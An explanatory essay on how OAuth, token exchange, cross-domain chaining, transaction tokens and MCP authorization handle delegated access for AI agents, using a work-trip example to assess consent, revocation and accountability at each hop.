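# What AI agent identity and delegation standards assume about human oversight

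## How delegated access works and what overseeing it would require

AI agents are programs that repeatedly call a language model and use tools or services until they finish a task. An agent that reads someone's calendar or files their expenses needs access to accounts belonging to that person or their employer. Technical standards set out how the agent gets this access, how it proves whom it is acting for, and how the access ends. Most of them build on OAuth 2.0, a 2012 framework that lets software get limited access to someone's account without the password. Anyone who has connected a scheduling app to an online calendar has probably used it.

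OAuth was developed for websites and phone apps. Agents now use it too, and how much control a person keeps over them depends partly on what OAuth requires.

### A work trip

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a work trip. The agent reads her calendar to find free days, calls a travel company's agent, which books the flight and the hotel, and files the expense. Even this small errand involves a fair number of parties:

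- the employee, who gives the instruction;
- her employer, which pays for the trip and controls her work accounts through an administrator and an identity provider, the service that signs staff in;
- the company that runs the agent;
- the calendar service;
- the travel company, with an agent of its own;
- the expense system;
- the colleagues and clients whose names appear in her calendar.

The people listed in the calendar have no say in any of this. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "data subject" for a person the data describe who takes no part in the authorization. The agent's principal, the person or organization on whose authority it acts, is also harder to identify than it looks, because the employee gave the order but the money and the accounts belong to her employer.

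### The OAuth roles and the authorization code flow

Before OAuth, an application that wanted a user's data usually asked for the user's password. The application could then do anything the user could do, and the user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other application that used it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) replaced the shared password with access tokens, which are separate credentials for each application, and divided the work among four roles.

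The resource owner can grant access to the data. The client is the software that wants access, in this case the agent or the application that runs it. The authorization server checks the request and issues tokens, and the resource server holds the data and accepts or rejects those tokens. In Hardt's example, a woman lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. On the work trip, the calendar service is the resource server. The resource owner could be the employee or her employer, because Hardt defines the role as any "entity capable of granting access", which need not be a person.

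The usual way to get a token is the authorization code flow. In the current version, by Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, it runs as follows:

1. The agent's application sends the employee's browser to the calendar's authorization server. The link carries the application's identifier, a return address, and normally the scope it wants, which is a label for a kind of access, such as reading the calendar without changing it. It also carries a code challenge, which is a hash of a random secret that the application keeps.
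2. The employee signs in at the authorization server. The application never sees her password.
3. The server establishes whether she grants or denies the request, typically with a consent screen.
4. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the application with an authorization code. The code works once, and its recommended maximum lifetime is ten minutes.
5. The application sends the code and the original secret straight to the authorization server. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the challenge, which confirms that the application redeeming the code is the one that asked for it.
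6. The server returns an access token and, if its operator so chooses, a refresh token. In the sample response the access token lasts 3,600 seconds.
7. The application presents the access token to the calendar service with each call. The service checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the request, and returns the appointments.
8. When the access token expires, the application trades the refresh token for a new one. The new token cannot carry more scope than the employee granted, but she does not have to be there.

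The employee acts only when she signs in and answers the consent screen. Hardt and colleagues present this as a simplification because the authorization server applies its policies when it creates a token, and the resource server then only has to validate it. For oversight, this means the human decides before the agent has done anything. Unless the calendar service sets its own limits, an agent with a token for reading the calendar can use it for one lookup or ten thousand.

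Delegated access can also last a long time. Hardt and colleagues let the authorization server decide how long a refresh token lasts, and give as one possibility a token whose expiry is extended as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that policy, an agent that checks the calendar each morning could keep its access for years after the user approves it once. Many access tokens are also bearer tokens, which Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares to cash because a thief can use them as easily as the owner. Hardt and colleagues recommend tying tokens cryptographically to the software that should hold them, but do not require it.

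Despite what the diagram suggests, the user may not even see a consent screen. In both the 2012 and the 2026 text, the authorization server may get its decision "by asking the resource owner or by establishing approval via other means". A rule that an administrator set last year would fit that wording.

### What the 2012 design took for granted

Hardt designed the framework around applications on a web server that people use through a browser, applications that run inside the browser, and applications installed on the user's device. In each case, a person is at a screen, and the authorization code flow works only if the client can reach that person's browser.

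In 2012, refresh tokens already let ordinary applications work while their users were away. With an agent, though, the need for a permission may also arise while the user is away. Chen and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday afternoon she gets a prompt to approve two scopes, one for booking parks and one for writing to her calendar. Nothing on the screen connects the prompt to Monday's instruction, so it looks much like a phishing attempt. She may want to know which park it is and what it costs, but she can only grant or deny the request. Chen and colleagues argue that OAuth has relied on the user's short-term memory to supply the context.

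More frequent prompts would also cause problems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, predicts that users will face thousands of authorization requests and approve them by reflex. The paper gives no measurements to support this, but it seems unlikely that anyone would read thousands of consent screens.

The 2012 design also assumed a single known application. A client registers with the authorization server before the flow begins, and the user sees a particular company asking for particular access. Hardt did not forbid unregistered clients but left them out of scope. According to the essay *OAuth for open world ecosystems*, OAuth matured because its operators configured clients and servers to know each other in advance, whereas agents encounter tools and servers at runtime that they were never configured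 to use. Automatic registration lets them connect without that configuration, but South warns that open registration produces large numbers of anonymous clients. Hardt and colleagues concede that authenticating such a client shows only that the same software has come back, not who made it.

In the work trip example, the problem appears at the second hop, from the employee's agent to the travel company's agent. The employee approved her own agent, but the travel company's agent is a different company's program and did not appear on any consent screen she saw. An extension to OAuth allows one token to name both a user and the agent acting for her, but the 2012 framework does not specify what tokens contain.

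The idea of a scope depends on predictable behavior, an assumption Hardt never wrote down. Someone who lets a printing service see her photos can guess what it will do with them, because developers wrote out the program's steps beforehand. South writes that a button click is a clear and auditable grant of intent, while an agent has to work out what a forwarded email thread or a voice message authorizes, and may not act the same way each time. If the employee asks for "somewhere near the client's office", a scope for booking hotels covers both a cheap room and a suite. Chen and colleagues add that ordinary scopes cannot express a spending limit or a cap on requests per hour.

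Consent never guaranteed good conduct from ordinary software either. Hardt and colleagues describe consent phishing, in which an attacker registers an application and sends the victim a link to the genuine authorization server. The victim signs in safely, sees a trustworthy-looking prompt, and grants the application access to her data. Still, the developer of a conventional application can at least state in advance what it will do with a permission, which the operator of an agent often cannot do.

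How much this matters depends on the task. South judges that OAuth 2.1 works well when an agent stays within one organization's systems and the user is present, but may fall short when the agent crosses organizations, runs unattended, or serves several people at once. It therefore suits reading the employee's calendar while she waits, but may not suit the call to the travel company or an expense that the agent files weeks later.

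Chen and colleagues, whose affiliations include China Mobile and Huawei, go further and see "fundamental mismatches" with OAuth. They wrote their document to prompt work on new extensions, so one would expect them to list many gaps. But the people who maintain OAuth are asking similar questions. Flanagan reports that the OAuth working group spent a series of meetings in September 2026 on whether long-standing assumptions still hold. Charter text for the group from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, lists delegation to automated agents across several organizations as work to do.

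### Consent, revocability and accountability

Human oversight of an agent that acts through these standards means that an identifiable person can decide what the agent may do, see what it did, and stop it. A standard can support one of these abilities well and another hardly at all.

Consent varies in who gives it, what it covers, and when it is given. The employee might approve calendar access for herself, or an administrator might approve it for the whole staff. The approval might cover a scope, a whole trip, or one hotel at one price. It might come when she first connects the agent or just before the agent pays.

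Revocability depends on who can stop the agent, how fast, and how far the stop reaches. If the client cancels the meeting, the employee wants the agent to stop the booking but carry on with her other work. Chen and colleagues find stopping a single task impractical at present, because standard OAuth revocation works on one token at a time and an application would have to keep its own record of which tokens belong to which task. A stop also might not reach the travel company's agent, and it can't recover the price of a nonrefundable ticket that has already been bought.

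Accountability depends on who can be identified afterwards, and on what evidence. Chen and colleagues distinguish the authority that a token grants from evidence of a particular act. If the employee disputes the hotel bill, a valid booking token in the log proves that the agent had permission to book something, but not that she chose this hotel at this price. The log may not even show that an agent was involved because, as South observes, services often cannot tell an agent's actions from the user's.

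### Reading a standard for what it requires

How far a standard secures any of this depends on a few capitalized words. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, fixed their meaning for IETF documents. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks something that an implementer may leave out for a valid reason, after weighing the full implications. MAY marks a free choice. Whatever the authors declare out of scope, they leave to the people who build and deploy the system. The same sorting works for every mechanism that gives an agent access, and for the OAuth 2.1 draft it comes out like this:

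| Provision | Level |
|---|---|
| The resource server checks each token's expiry and scope | MUST |
| A client asks, when refreshing, for more scope than the user granted | MUST NOT |
| The consent prompt names the application, who registered it, and the scopes it wants | SHOULD |
| Users and administrators can see which applications have access, and revoke it | SHOULD |
| The authorization server cancels refresh tokens after a password change | MAY |
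| How the user signs in | Out of scope |

The mandatory rules in this selection protect tokens, while the provisions that would help a person understand and control what she has approved are recommendations. A server can therefore conform without a page listing connected applications if its operator has a valid reason for omitting it. This has changed little since 2012, when Hardt recommended that the server tell the user about the client, the scope and the lifetime of the access. The 2026 draft still only recommends it.

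That doesn't necessarily mean the authors thought consent unimportant. Bradner tells them to use imperatives such as MUST sparingly, where systems need them to work together or where they limit harmful behavior, and two servers can exchange tokens whatever the consent screen shows. But the allowance for harm seems to leave room for a MUST, especially in a document that describes consent phishing. Many providers may follow the recommendations and some may ignore the requirements, but the wording shows what a user can count on from a product that conforms.

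A document's standing also matters. The IETF publishes its finished work as numbered RFCs, but not every RFC is a standard. Some record best current practice, and others are informational or experimental. IETF's *About RFCs* notes that many standards never get past the first official stage, "Proposed Standard". Proposals start as Internet-Drafts, which lapse after six months unless someone renews them. Anyone can post an individual draft, and drafts have "no formal status", according to IETF's *Internet-Drafts*. A group of IETF participants can agree to develop a draft, which makes it a working group draft with a file name beginning with "draft-ietf". *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel and Crocker, 2014) cautions that adoption is not approval and does not guarantee an RFC. Companies and consortia publish industry specifications under their own rules. One example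 is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to use outside tools.

Developers often build on a draft before the IETF has approved it. OAuth 2.1 was still a working group draft in September 2026, and the group planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026. South had reported almost a year earlier that the MCP community had settled on OAuth 2.1 as its standard framework.

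## Token exchange: naming the user and the agent in one token

With an ordinary OAuth access token, the calendar service may be unable to tell the employee's agent from the employee herself. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way for software to trade one token for another, and a way for the new token to name both a user and the party acting for her. The IETF published it in January 2020 as RFC 8693, a Proposed Standard. It was designed for chains of servers, in which a website receives a user's token and has to call a backend service for that user. An agent that hands part of a job to another agent is in a similar position, and many later proposals for agents build on this RFC.

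### The request and the response

The client, here the agent's application, sends one request straight to the authorization server. The main parameters are:

| Parameter | Level | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | REQUIRED | A token for the party on whose behalf the client is asking, here the employee |
| `actor_token` | OPTIONAL | A token for the party that will act, here the agent |
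| `audience` | OPTIONAL | The name of the service where the client wants to use the new token |
| `resource` | OPTIONAL | The web address of that service |
| `scope` | OPTIONAL | The kinds of access the client wants |
| `requested_token_type` | OPTIONAL | The kind of token the client wants back |

The authorization server MUST validate the subject token, and the actor token if there is one. If it accepts the request, it returns the new token, the token's type, and instructions for using it. It should normally state how long the token lasts, which is one minute in one of the RFC's examples and an hour in another. It has to state the token's scope only when that differs from what the client requested, and it tells the client, not the user.

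When a client lists several services and several scopes in one request, it is asking for every scope at every service, Jones and colleagues explain. An agent that asks for "read" and "write" at both the calendar and the expense system is therefore asking to write to both, even if it only needs to read the calendar. Jones and colleagues advise clients to be careful not to ask for too much, but the server has to catch excessive requests.

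### Impersonation and delegation

The new token can take two forms. With impersonation, it identifies only the employee, and any service that receives it is, as far as it can tell, dealing with her. With delegation, the token names the employee as its subject and the agent as the actor, so the service can see that one is representing the other. The actor goes in a claim called `act`. (A claim is a named statement inside a signed token.)

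A client that sends only the required parameters can get impersonation but not delegation, because delegation needs an actor token. Even if the client sends one, Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to issue a token that names both the user and the agent. Whether the calendar service learns that an agent was involved therefore depends on choices made by the agent's developer and the server's operator, not by the employee.

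The server can still restrict an impersonation token's scope or lifetime, or limit it to a single use. An operator may prefer impersonation because existing services need no changes. But it removes the information a user would need to tell her own actions from the agent's.

A second claim, `may_act`, can go in the employee's own token to identify who is allowed to act for her. The authorization server can check it before granting an exchange but isn't required to. The claim holds only the permitted actor's identity. Jones and colleagues rule out expiry times and audiences inside it, so it can't limit her assistant to this trip or this week. The server that issued her token writes the claim and doesn't have to ask her first.

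### The work trip in three tokens

Suppose the employer runs an authorization server, and the travel company's agent has registered there as a client. The employer also runs a payment service that pays for travel from a company account. After the employee signs in, her agent's application holds a token for her with these contents, leaving out times and the signature:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
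  "aud": "https://login.employer.example",
  "sub": "employee@employer.example",
  "scope": "calendar.read travel.book travel.pay",
  "may_act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" }
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the audience, and `sub` the subject. The agent sends this as the subject token, adds an actor token of its own, and asks for a token to use with the travel company. The server finds the agent's name in `may_act` and issues:

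```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://agent.travel.example",
  "sub": "employee@employer.example",
  "scope": "travel.book travel.pay",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" }
}
```

The travel company's agent receives this token with the request for a flight and a hotel. To charge the hotel to the company account, it makes an exchange of its own, with the token it was sent as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. It gets:

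```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://pay.employer.example",
  "sub": "employee@employer.example",
  "scope": "travel.pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.travel.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` names the current actor, and each `act` nested inside it names an earlier one. The payment service can therefore determine that the travel company's agent is acting for the employee and that her assistant gave it the task.

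Jones and colleagues write that when the service decides whether to allow the payment, it MUST consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the employer learns that someone has hijacked the assistant, a payment service that follows the RFC can't reject the third token for naming the assistant, because the current actor is the travel company's agent, which the employer has no complaint about. The employer would have to act elsewhere, for instance by making its authorization server refuse further exchanges that involve the assistant. The nested names may still help someone who investigates the payment later.

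The recipient of a token also has to trust the server that wrote the history, because the nested entries carry no signatures from the earlier agents. Jones and colleagues allow a server to record a chain by nesting but don't require it to, and they don't cover what it should do when the same agent exchanges a token twice. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the RFC has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a delegation path over several exchanges. Their draft proposes six profiles, which differ in how much of the path a token discloses. Full disclosure would suit an auditor, but a travel company may not want every hotel to see which suppliers handled a booking.

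### What the authorization server decides alone

The employee took no part in either exchange. In each, a program sent a request and a server responded, with no sign-in page or consent screen. The RFC does not cover how the client obtained the first token, so her consent, if she gave any, came earlier and under other rules. The RFC also lets the server issue a refresh token when the client needs access after the original credential has expired, such as when the user is not present. It lets the server's operator decide whether clients must authenticate, but Jones and colleagues warn that without authentication, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

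In the example, the scope shrinks from three labels to two and then to one because the employer configured its server that way. Jones and colleagues do not require the new token's scope to fit inside the old one's, so the server could have added `expenses.approve` to the third token and still conformed to the RFC. OAuth 2.1 forbids a client from widening its scope when it refreshes a token, but for exchanges Jones and colleagues only suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse.

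Security researchers call the missing rule attenuation, which means that each new holder of delegated authority should get no more than the previous holder had. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, observes that in systems that do support several hops, often only the issuer's policy enforces this rule. The payment service receives a token with the scope `travel.pay` but cannot check from the token whether the assistant ever held that scope. That may be acceptable when the employer runs both the authorization server and the payment service, but it is a weaker arrangement when they belong to different companies.

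### Between organizations, and inside one

The example relied on the travel company's agent having registered with the employer's authorization server. A travel company with thousands of corporate customers would have to register with thousands of servers. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a way to carry identity and authorization from one organization's OAuth system into another's:

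1. The employee's agent exchanges its token at the employer's authorization server for an authorization grant, a signed statement meant for the travel company's authorization server.
2. The agent presents the grant to the travel company's server.
3. If that server trusts the employer's server and accepts the grant, it issues an access token of its own, and the agent uses this to call the travel service.
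4. If the booking then has to reach a hotel chain's systems, the travel company repeats the procedure with the hotel chain.

This gives each organization control over tokens for its own services. It also means two or more servers, with different operators and policies, decide in turn how much of the original permission carries over, and again no step requires the employee. ID-JAG follows the same pattern, with an administrator approving such a connection instead of the user.

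In August 2026, the draft was in the queue for publication as a Proposed Standard, which put it closer to being finished than the other extensions to RFC 8693 discussed here. According to its IETF write-up, it has strong support in the working group and many implementations, including one in Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server.

Inside the travel company, one request may pass through separate programs for fares, seats, payment and loyalty points. In the working group draft *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose a token that carries the user's identity, the software's identity and the authorization context through all of these programs. The token works only within one trusted domain. A separate draft, *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026), connects the two mechanisms. It would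 let a program inside the travel company exchange its transaction token for a grant that the hotel chain's server accepts.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the idea to work that passes between agents. At each handover, a token service replaces the token and updates a field about the agent's context, but leaves `sub` and `act` unchanged. This preserves a record of who began the transaction. It also seems to change the meaning of `act`, which Jones and colleagues use for the current actor. An earlier version had a separate field, "principal", for the human or system that set the agent to work, but allowed implementers to omit it for agents that operate independently. Such an agent's token could pass through every internal service without naming any person.

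### Putting the agent on the consent screen

If exchanges run without the user, one remedy is to tell her about the agent before they begin. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) tried this in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* by modifying the ordinary authorization code flow. They chose that flow over RFC 8693 because, in their view, RFC 8693 has no way to obtain a user's explicit consent for an agent through her browser and doesn't specify where the subject token comes from.

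When the client sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, it must include a `requested_actor` parameter that identifies the agent. The server must check that it recognizes the agent, and it then ties the authorization code to the user, the client application and the agent. To redeem the code, the client must supply the agent's credential, and the server must confirm that the credential belongs to the agent named in `requested_actor`. The resulting access token must name the agent in `act`. Another agent could not use the employee's approval without the named agent's credential, a protection that the 2012 framework does not ensure.

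Senarath and Dissanayaka promise "explicit user consent" in their abstract, but their detailed rules are weaker. The authorization server MAY display a consent screen, and if it does, the screen SHOULD identify the client, the agent and the scopes. The server must therefore check the agent's identity but doesn't have to tell the user about it. The agent's identifier must also be unique and intelligible to the server, but it doesn't have to make sense to a person. The agent in their sample token is called `actor-finance-v1`, which would tell most employees very little.

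The design covers only an agent the client can name in advance. The employee could approve her assistant this way, but the flow does not cover the travel company's agent if the assistant finds it later. A service that refuses a request can trigger a new consent request, but this again requires someone at a browser. Senarath and Dissanayaka, both of the software company WSO2, posted the proposal as an individual draft in May 2025 and last revised it that August. The draft expired in February 2026.

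### Requirements for chains that cross organizations

Reece considers the problem from the travel company's side. A service receives a request from an agent belonging to an organization it may never have dealt with. The service must establish who is acting, with what authority, through which intermediaries and for which person, preferably without contacting that organization on every call. Contacting it each time would add delay and reveal each use of the agent's authority to the employer's server. Reece's draft, still an individual draft in August 2026, lists ten requirements for designing a token format but does not propose one.

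To close gaps in token exchange, a recipient must be able to verify, using only the authority passed to it, that no hop in the chain has more authority than the one before it and that no intermediary has changed the identity of the person at the start. It must also check separately whether the agent may perform this type of action and whether the person behind it is entitled to this particular resource. A system that checks only the first might let an agent with permission to change bookings change another person's booking. But if the agent inherits all of the person's rights, anyone who takes over the agent gets them all too.

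The tenth requirement is that some actions, such as a payment above a threshold, can be marked as needing a human decision when the agent is about to act. The delegated authority must include this condition, which later agents can tighten but not remove. On the work trip, the employer could require approval for any hotel over a certain price, and the travel company's agent could not remove that condition by passing the job on.

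Current formats seem unable to do this. Reece includes reports from the developers of EMILIA and OASNT, two systems that implement much of the requirement, including approvals tied to one exact action. Neither system carries the marking through the delegation chain. EMILIA's developer attributes this to the token formats it has to work with, while OASNT keeps the rule in the receiving service's own policy and hasn't tried to put it in the chain. Reece takes the fact that neither does so as a sign that existing formats can't express the condition. Reece also reports having an implementation that covers all ten requirements, but leaves its details to later documents.

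These requirements hold only if the delegated token is the agent's only means of access, an assumption Reece states explicitly. An agent that also has the employee's password or a logged-in browser session can bypass the delegation chain. A service could then verify a correctly narrowed delegation even though the agent got its access another way.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) built and measured a token that meets the first of Reece's requirements. Under OAuth, an agent must ask the authorization server for a narrower token to pass on less authority than it has. With the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), the agent can add the restriction itself.

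The token is a chain of signed blocks, based on an existing format called Biscuit. The first block limits which tools the agents may use, how much they may spend, how many times they may delegate, and how long the permission lasts. Each agent that delegates adds a block that names the next agent and gives its narrower limits and the reason for the delegation. A recipient evaluates all the blocks together, so a later block can add conditions but cannot cancel an earlier one. In Prakash's example, the first agent may use any tool and spend $5.00. It allows a second agent to search and browse with a limit of $0.50, and the second agent allows a third only to search, with a limit of $0.10. The last agent can add a block stating what it did and what the work cost.

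Anyone with the right public keys can check the whole chain without contacting an authorization server at the time. This was cheap in Prakash's tests, which used versions written in Python and Rust:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Token size with no delegation | 444 to 520 bytes |
| Token size after five delegations | 2,196 to 2,448 bytes |
| Time to verify after five delegations | 0.45 to 0.75 milliseconds |
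| Time added to a tool call with no authentication | 0.18 milliseconds |
| Share of total time in a two-agent task using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.086% |

The two-agent task ran only ten times, and every test used a single machine, so these figures leave out network delays. Even so, the language model took about 2.7 seconds per task and the protocol about 2.4 milliseconds, so the time cryptography adds doesn't look like a reason to avoid such tokens.

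The security results are harder to interpret. Prakash made 600 attempts to break the rules, 100 in each of six categories, and AIP rejected them all. Plain signed tokens stopped the attempts in four categories but missed those that delegated more times than permitted or without giving a reason. AIP itself introduces both of those rules, so a plain token was bound to miss the violations. Prakash lists a comparison with a working OAuth 2.1 system, which would matter more, as a next step. Nested `act` claims can record the original authorization chain if the server keeps it, so Prakash's claim that token exchange leaves no record of the chain is too strong.

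AIP would limit the damage a later agent could do, but it would give the employee little say. The first block may come from a human or a system, and AIP has no consent screen. AIP doesn't track spending against a token's limit, so an agent with a $200 limit could book two $200 rooms unless other software keeps count. The agent writes the closing report on its own actions, possibly with no one else countersigning it. The first version has no working system for revoking tokens and relies instead on their expiring in under an hour.

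### Whether the existing standards are enough

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and rated the main standards and proposals for agent identity. "Available" means ready for production, "partial" means that structural gaps remain, and "fails" means that the design is incompatible with agents. Their survey, dated April 2026, gave these ratings to the technical protocols and specifications:

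| Standard or proposal | Purpose | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Delegated access | Partial | No delegation over several hops |
| SAML | Signing in to websites through a browser | Fails | Assumes a human with a browser session |
| WIMSE and SPIFFE | Identities for running software | Available | Covers identity but not authorization |
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools | Partial | Leaves identity out of scope |
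| A2A | Communication between agents | Partial | Gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent |
| South's OpenID white paper | Identity management for agents | Partial | Its method of human approval does not scale |
| AIMS, an IETF draft | Combining existing standards for agents | Partial | Security sections unfinished |

Otsuka and colleagues give an "available" rating only to standards that establish which program is running, and those standards don't determine what the program may do. They also name five gaps they consider only partly covered: verifying an agent's intent, accountability when delegation repeats, protecting an agent's identity from hijacking and copying, seeing what agents do and enforcing limits on it, and the overhead of checking everything.

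Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically, at the third or fourth hop of a repeated delegation, which person authorized which agent to do what. The text of RFC 8693 supports this, because the token issuer records the nested actors without proof from the agents themselves. But the paper overstates the gap when it calls authorization over several hops "completely unaddressed". Token exchange, identity chaining and transaction tokens each address part of the problem, and the paper's ratings have no separate entry for any of them. The paper also points out that services share no vocabulary for comparing scopes, a practical obstacle that a better token format would not remove. A program can't tell from the labels whether `hotel.reserve` is narrower than `travel.book`.

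Some authors think most of the necessary parts already exist. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, explains how to combine existing mechanisms into secure, auditable delegation, with no new tokens, grant types or changes to authorization servers. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, agrees that the building blocks exist but finds no consistent way of using them. For example, the `act` claim has no standard label for the type of actor. In the RFC's examples, the actor is sometimes `admin@example.com`, apparently a person, and sometimes a web service. The claim may therefore show a calendar service that someone is acting for the employee, but not that the actor is an AI agent.

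Sweeney's position is fairly convincing within one organization. The employer can configure its authorization server to require an actor token for every exchange, check `may_act`, refuse any wider scope, and preserve the record of earlier actors. RFC 8693 permits all of this, and a stricter profile could make it mandatory. Even Prakash considers OAuth the better choice for connecting people to services within a single domain.

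The argument weakens once the travel company's server issues the next token. The employer can't see whether that server narrowed the scope, and the hotel chain has to trust the server's account of the earlier hops. Companies that already do business together might settle this with contracts and audits, as they do for other risks. Reece's requirements, and tokens like Prakash's, matter more if agents regularly deal with organizations their principals have never heard of, because they have no contract to rely on.

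## MCP authorization: connecting an agent to a tool

Token exchange only helps an agent that already has a token, and the employee's assistant has none when it first connects to her calendar. Many AI applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The calendar company runs an MCP server, which offers tools such as "list appointments" and "create event", and an MCP client inside the AI application calls them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits.

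The current text is the fifth revision, dated 28 July 2026. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace how authorization developed over the first four revisions, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what changed in the fifth:

| Revision | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
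| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for connections over the web |
| June 2025 | Discovery of the authorization server, and tokens for one MCP server only |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents as the preferred way for a client to identify itself |
| July 2026 | A check on which authorization server replied, and the deprecation of automatic registration |

### A first connection

Suppose the employee tells her assistant to use the calendar company's MCP server. The connection follows the steps in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*:

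| Step | What happens | Person involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal | The application sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it, links to a metadata document, and should list the scopes it needs. | The employee, who asked for the connection |
| 2. Discovery | The application reads the document, which names one or more authorization servers, and fetches the details of one. | Nobody |
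| 3. Identification | The application gives the web address of a file that describes it. | Nobody |
| 4. Sign-in and consent | The application opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. | The employee, who signs in and approves |
| 5. Token | The application trades a one-time code for an access token and perhaps a refresh token. | Nobody |
| 6. Use | The application sends the access token with every request. | Nobody, under the authorization rules |
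| 7. More scope | If a request needs scope that the token lacks, the MCP server should refuse it and list what is missing. The application should then ask for a new token. | The employee, if the authorization server asks her again |

Clients in the 2012 design were registered in advance, but an MCP client can start with only the MCP server's address. It then has to follow links from that server, which may be malicious. One risk is a mix-up attack, in which someone who controls one authorization server tricks the client into sending them a code issued by a legitimate one. Under the July revision, the client MUST record which authorization server it chose and, if the reply names the server that sent it, check that the two match before redeeming the code. Authorization servers SHOULD include their name in the reply, and a later revision is expected to make that a MUST. The Agentic AI Foundation,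 which hosts the MCP project, said in September 2026 that the relationships between these parties have to be "identified and validated explicitly".

The application MUST also state which MCP server the token is for. Each MCP server MUST reject tokens meant for any other service, so a malicious travel server could not use the token it received to read the employee's calendar. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, this protection works only if the authorization server supports it, but the application must name the MCP server either way.

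An MCP server also MUST NOT pass the employee's token on to another service. If the other service requires a token, the server has to get a separate one for it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives accountability as one reason. If the server forwarded the employee's token, the other service's logs could attribute the request to the wrong source, which would make an incident harder to investigate.

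### How an unfamiliar client identifies itself

In step 3, the application uses a client ID metadata document, a short file at a web address that its developer controls. The address serves as the application's identifier. For the employee's assistant, the file might contain:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Travel Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"]
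}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires these three fields. The authorization server MUST check that the identifier matches the file's address exactly, and that the return address in the application's request appears in the file. Clients and authorization servers SHOULD support the method. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) defines the method. It is a draft that had reached version 02 by July 2026, but the MCP revision released that month still refers to version 00.

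The file shows that whoever controls `assistant.example` published this description. It doesn't show that the company is honest or that its agent behaves well. The company also chooses the name that appears on the consent screen. In the original proposal for using these files, Model Context Protocol contributors wrote that trust comes "from the client's domain, not prior registration". An authorization server may accept any domain or only those its operator trusts.

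A metadata document still improves on dynamic client registration, in which a program asks each authorization server for a new identifier. South's warning about large numbers of anonymous clients was about this kind of open registration. A metadata document has the same address everywhere, so an operator could block an application by its domain. The July revision deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it as an option (MAY) for older servers, with at least twelve months before removal.

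Applications on a user's own computer can still be impersonated. Many of them receive the authorization code at a `localhost` address, which means "this computer". Another program on the same computer could present the assistant's public identifier and wait for the code at that address. The authorization server would fetch the assistant's real metadata document and show the employee the assistant's real name. According to Model Context Protocol guidance, metadata documents can't prevent this by themselves. Authorization servers MUST show the hostname of the return address and SHOULD add a warning if the client uses only `localhost` addresses. But every such application has the same hostname, so the employee learns very little from seeing it.

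The document also identifies an application rather than a particular agent, so everyone who uses Travel Assistant may share one identifier. MCP's authorization rules don't build on RFC 8693. An MCP server could still support tokens with an `act` claim, but the employee can't assume that it does.

### What the employee approves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification covers tokens in detail but leaves most of the consent screen to the authorization server. Its connection diagram includes the note "User authorizes", and the text makes the authorization server responsible for interacting with the user "if necessary", but the server's implementation details are out of scope. The server must follow OAuth 2.1, but that draft only recommends naming the application and the scopes, and it allows approval by means other than asking the user. Under an optional MCP extension, an employer's administrator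 approves connections.

The contents of the consent screen depend heavily on the MCP server. The client should request the scopes that the server listed when it refused the first request. If the server listed none, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but a developer might publish every scope the server has. The reason given for requesting the whole list in the November 2025 Model Context Protocol text was that a general-purpose client usually can't judge which scopes it needs, so the authorization server and the user could decide during consent.

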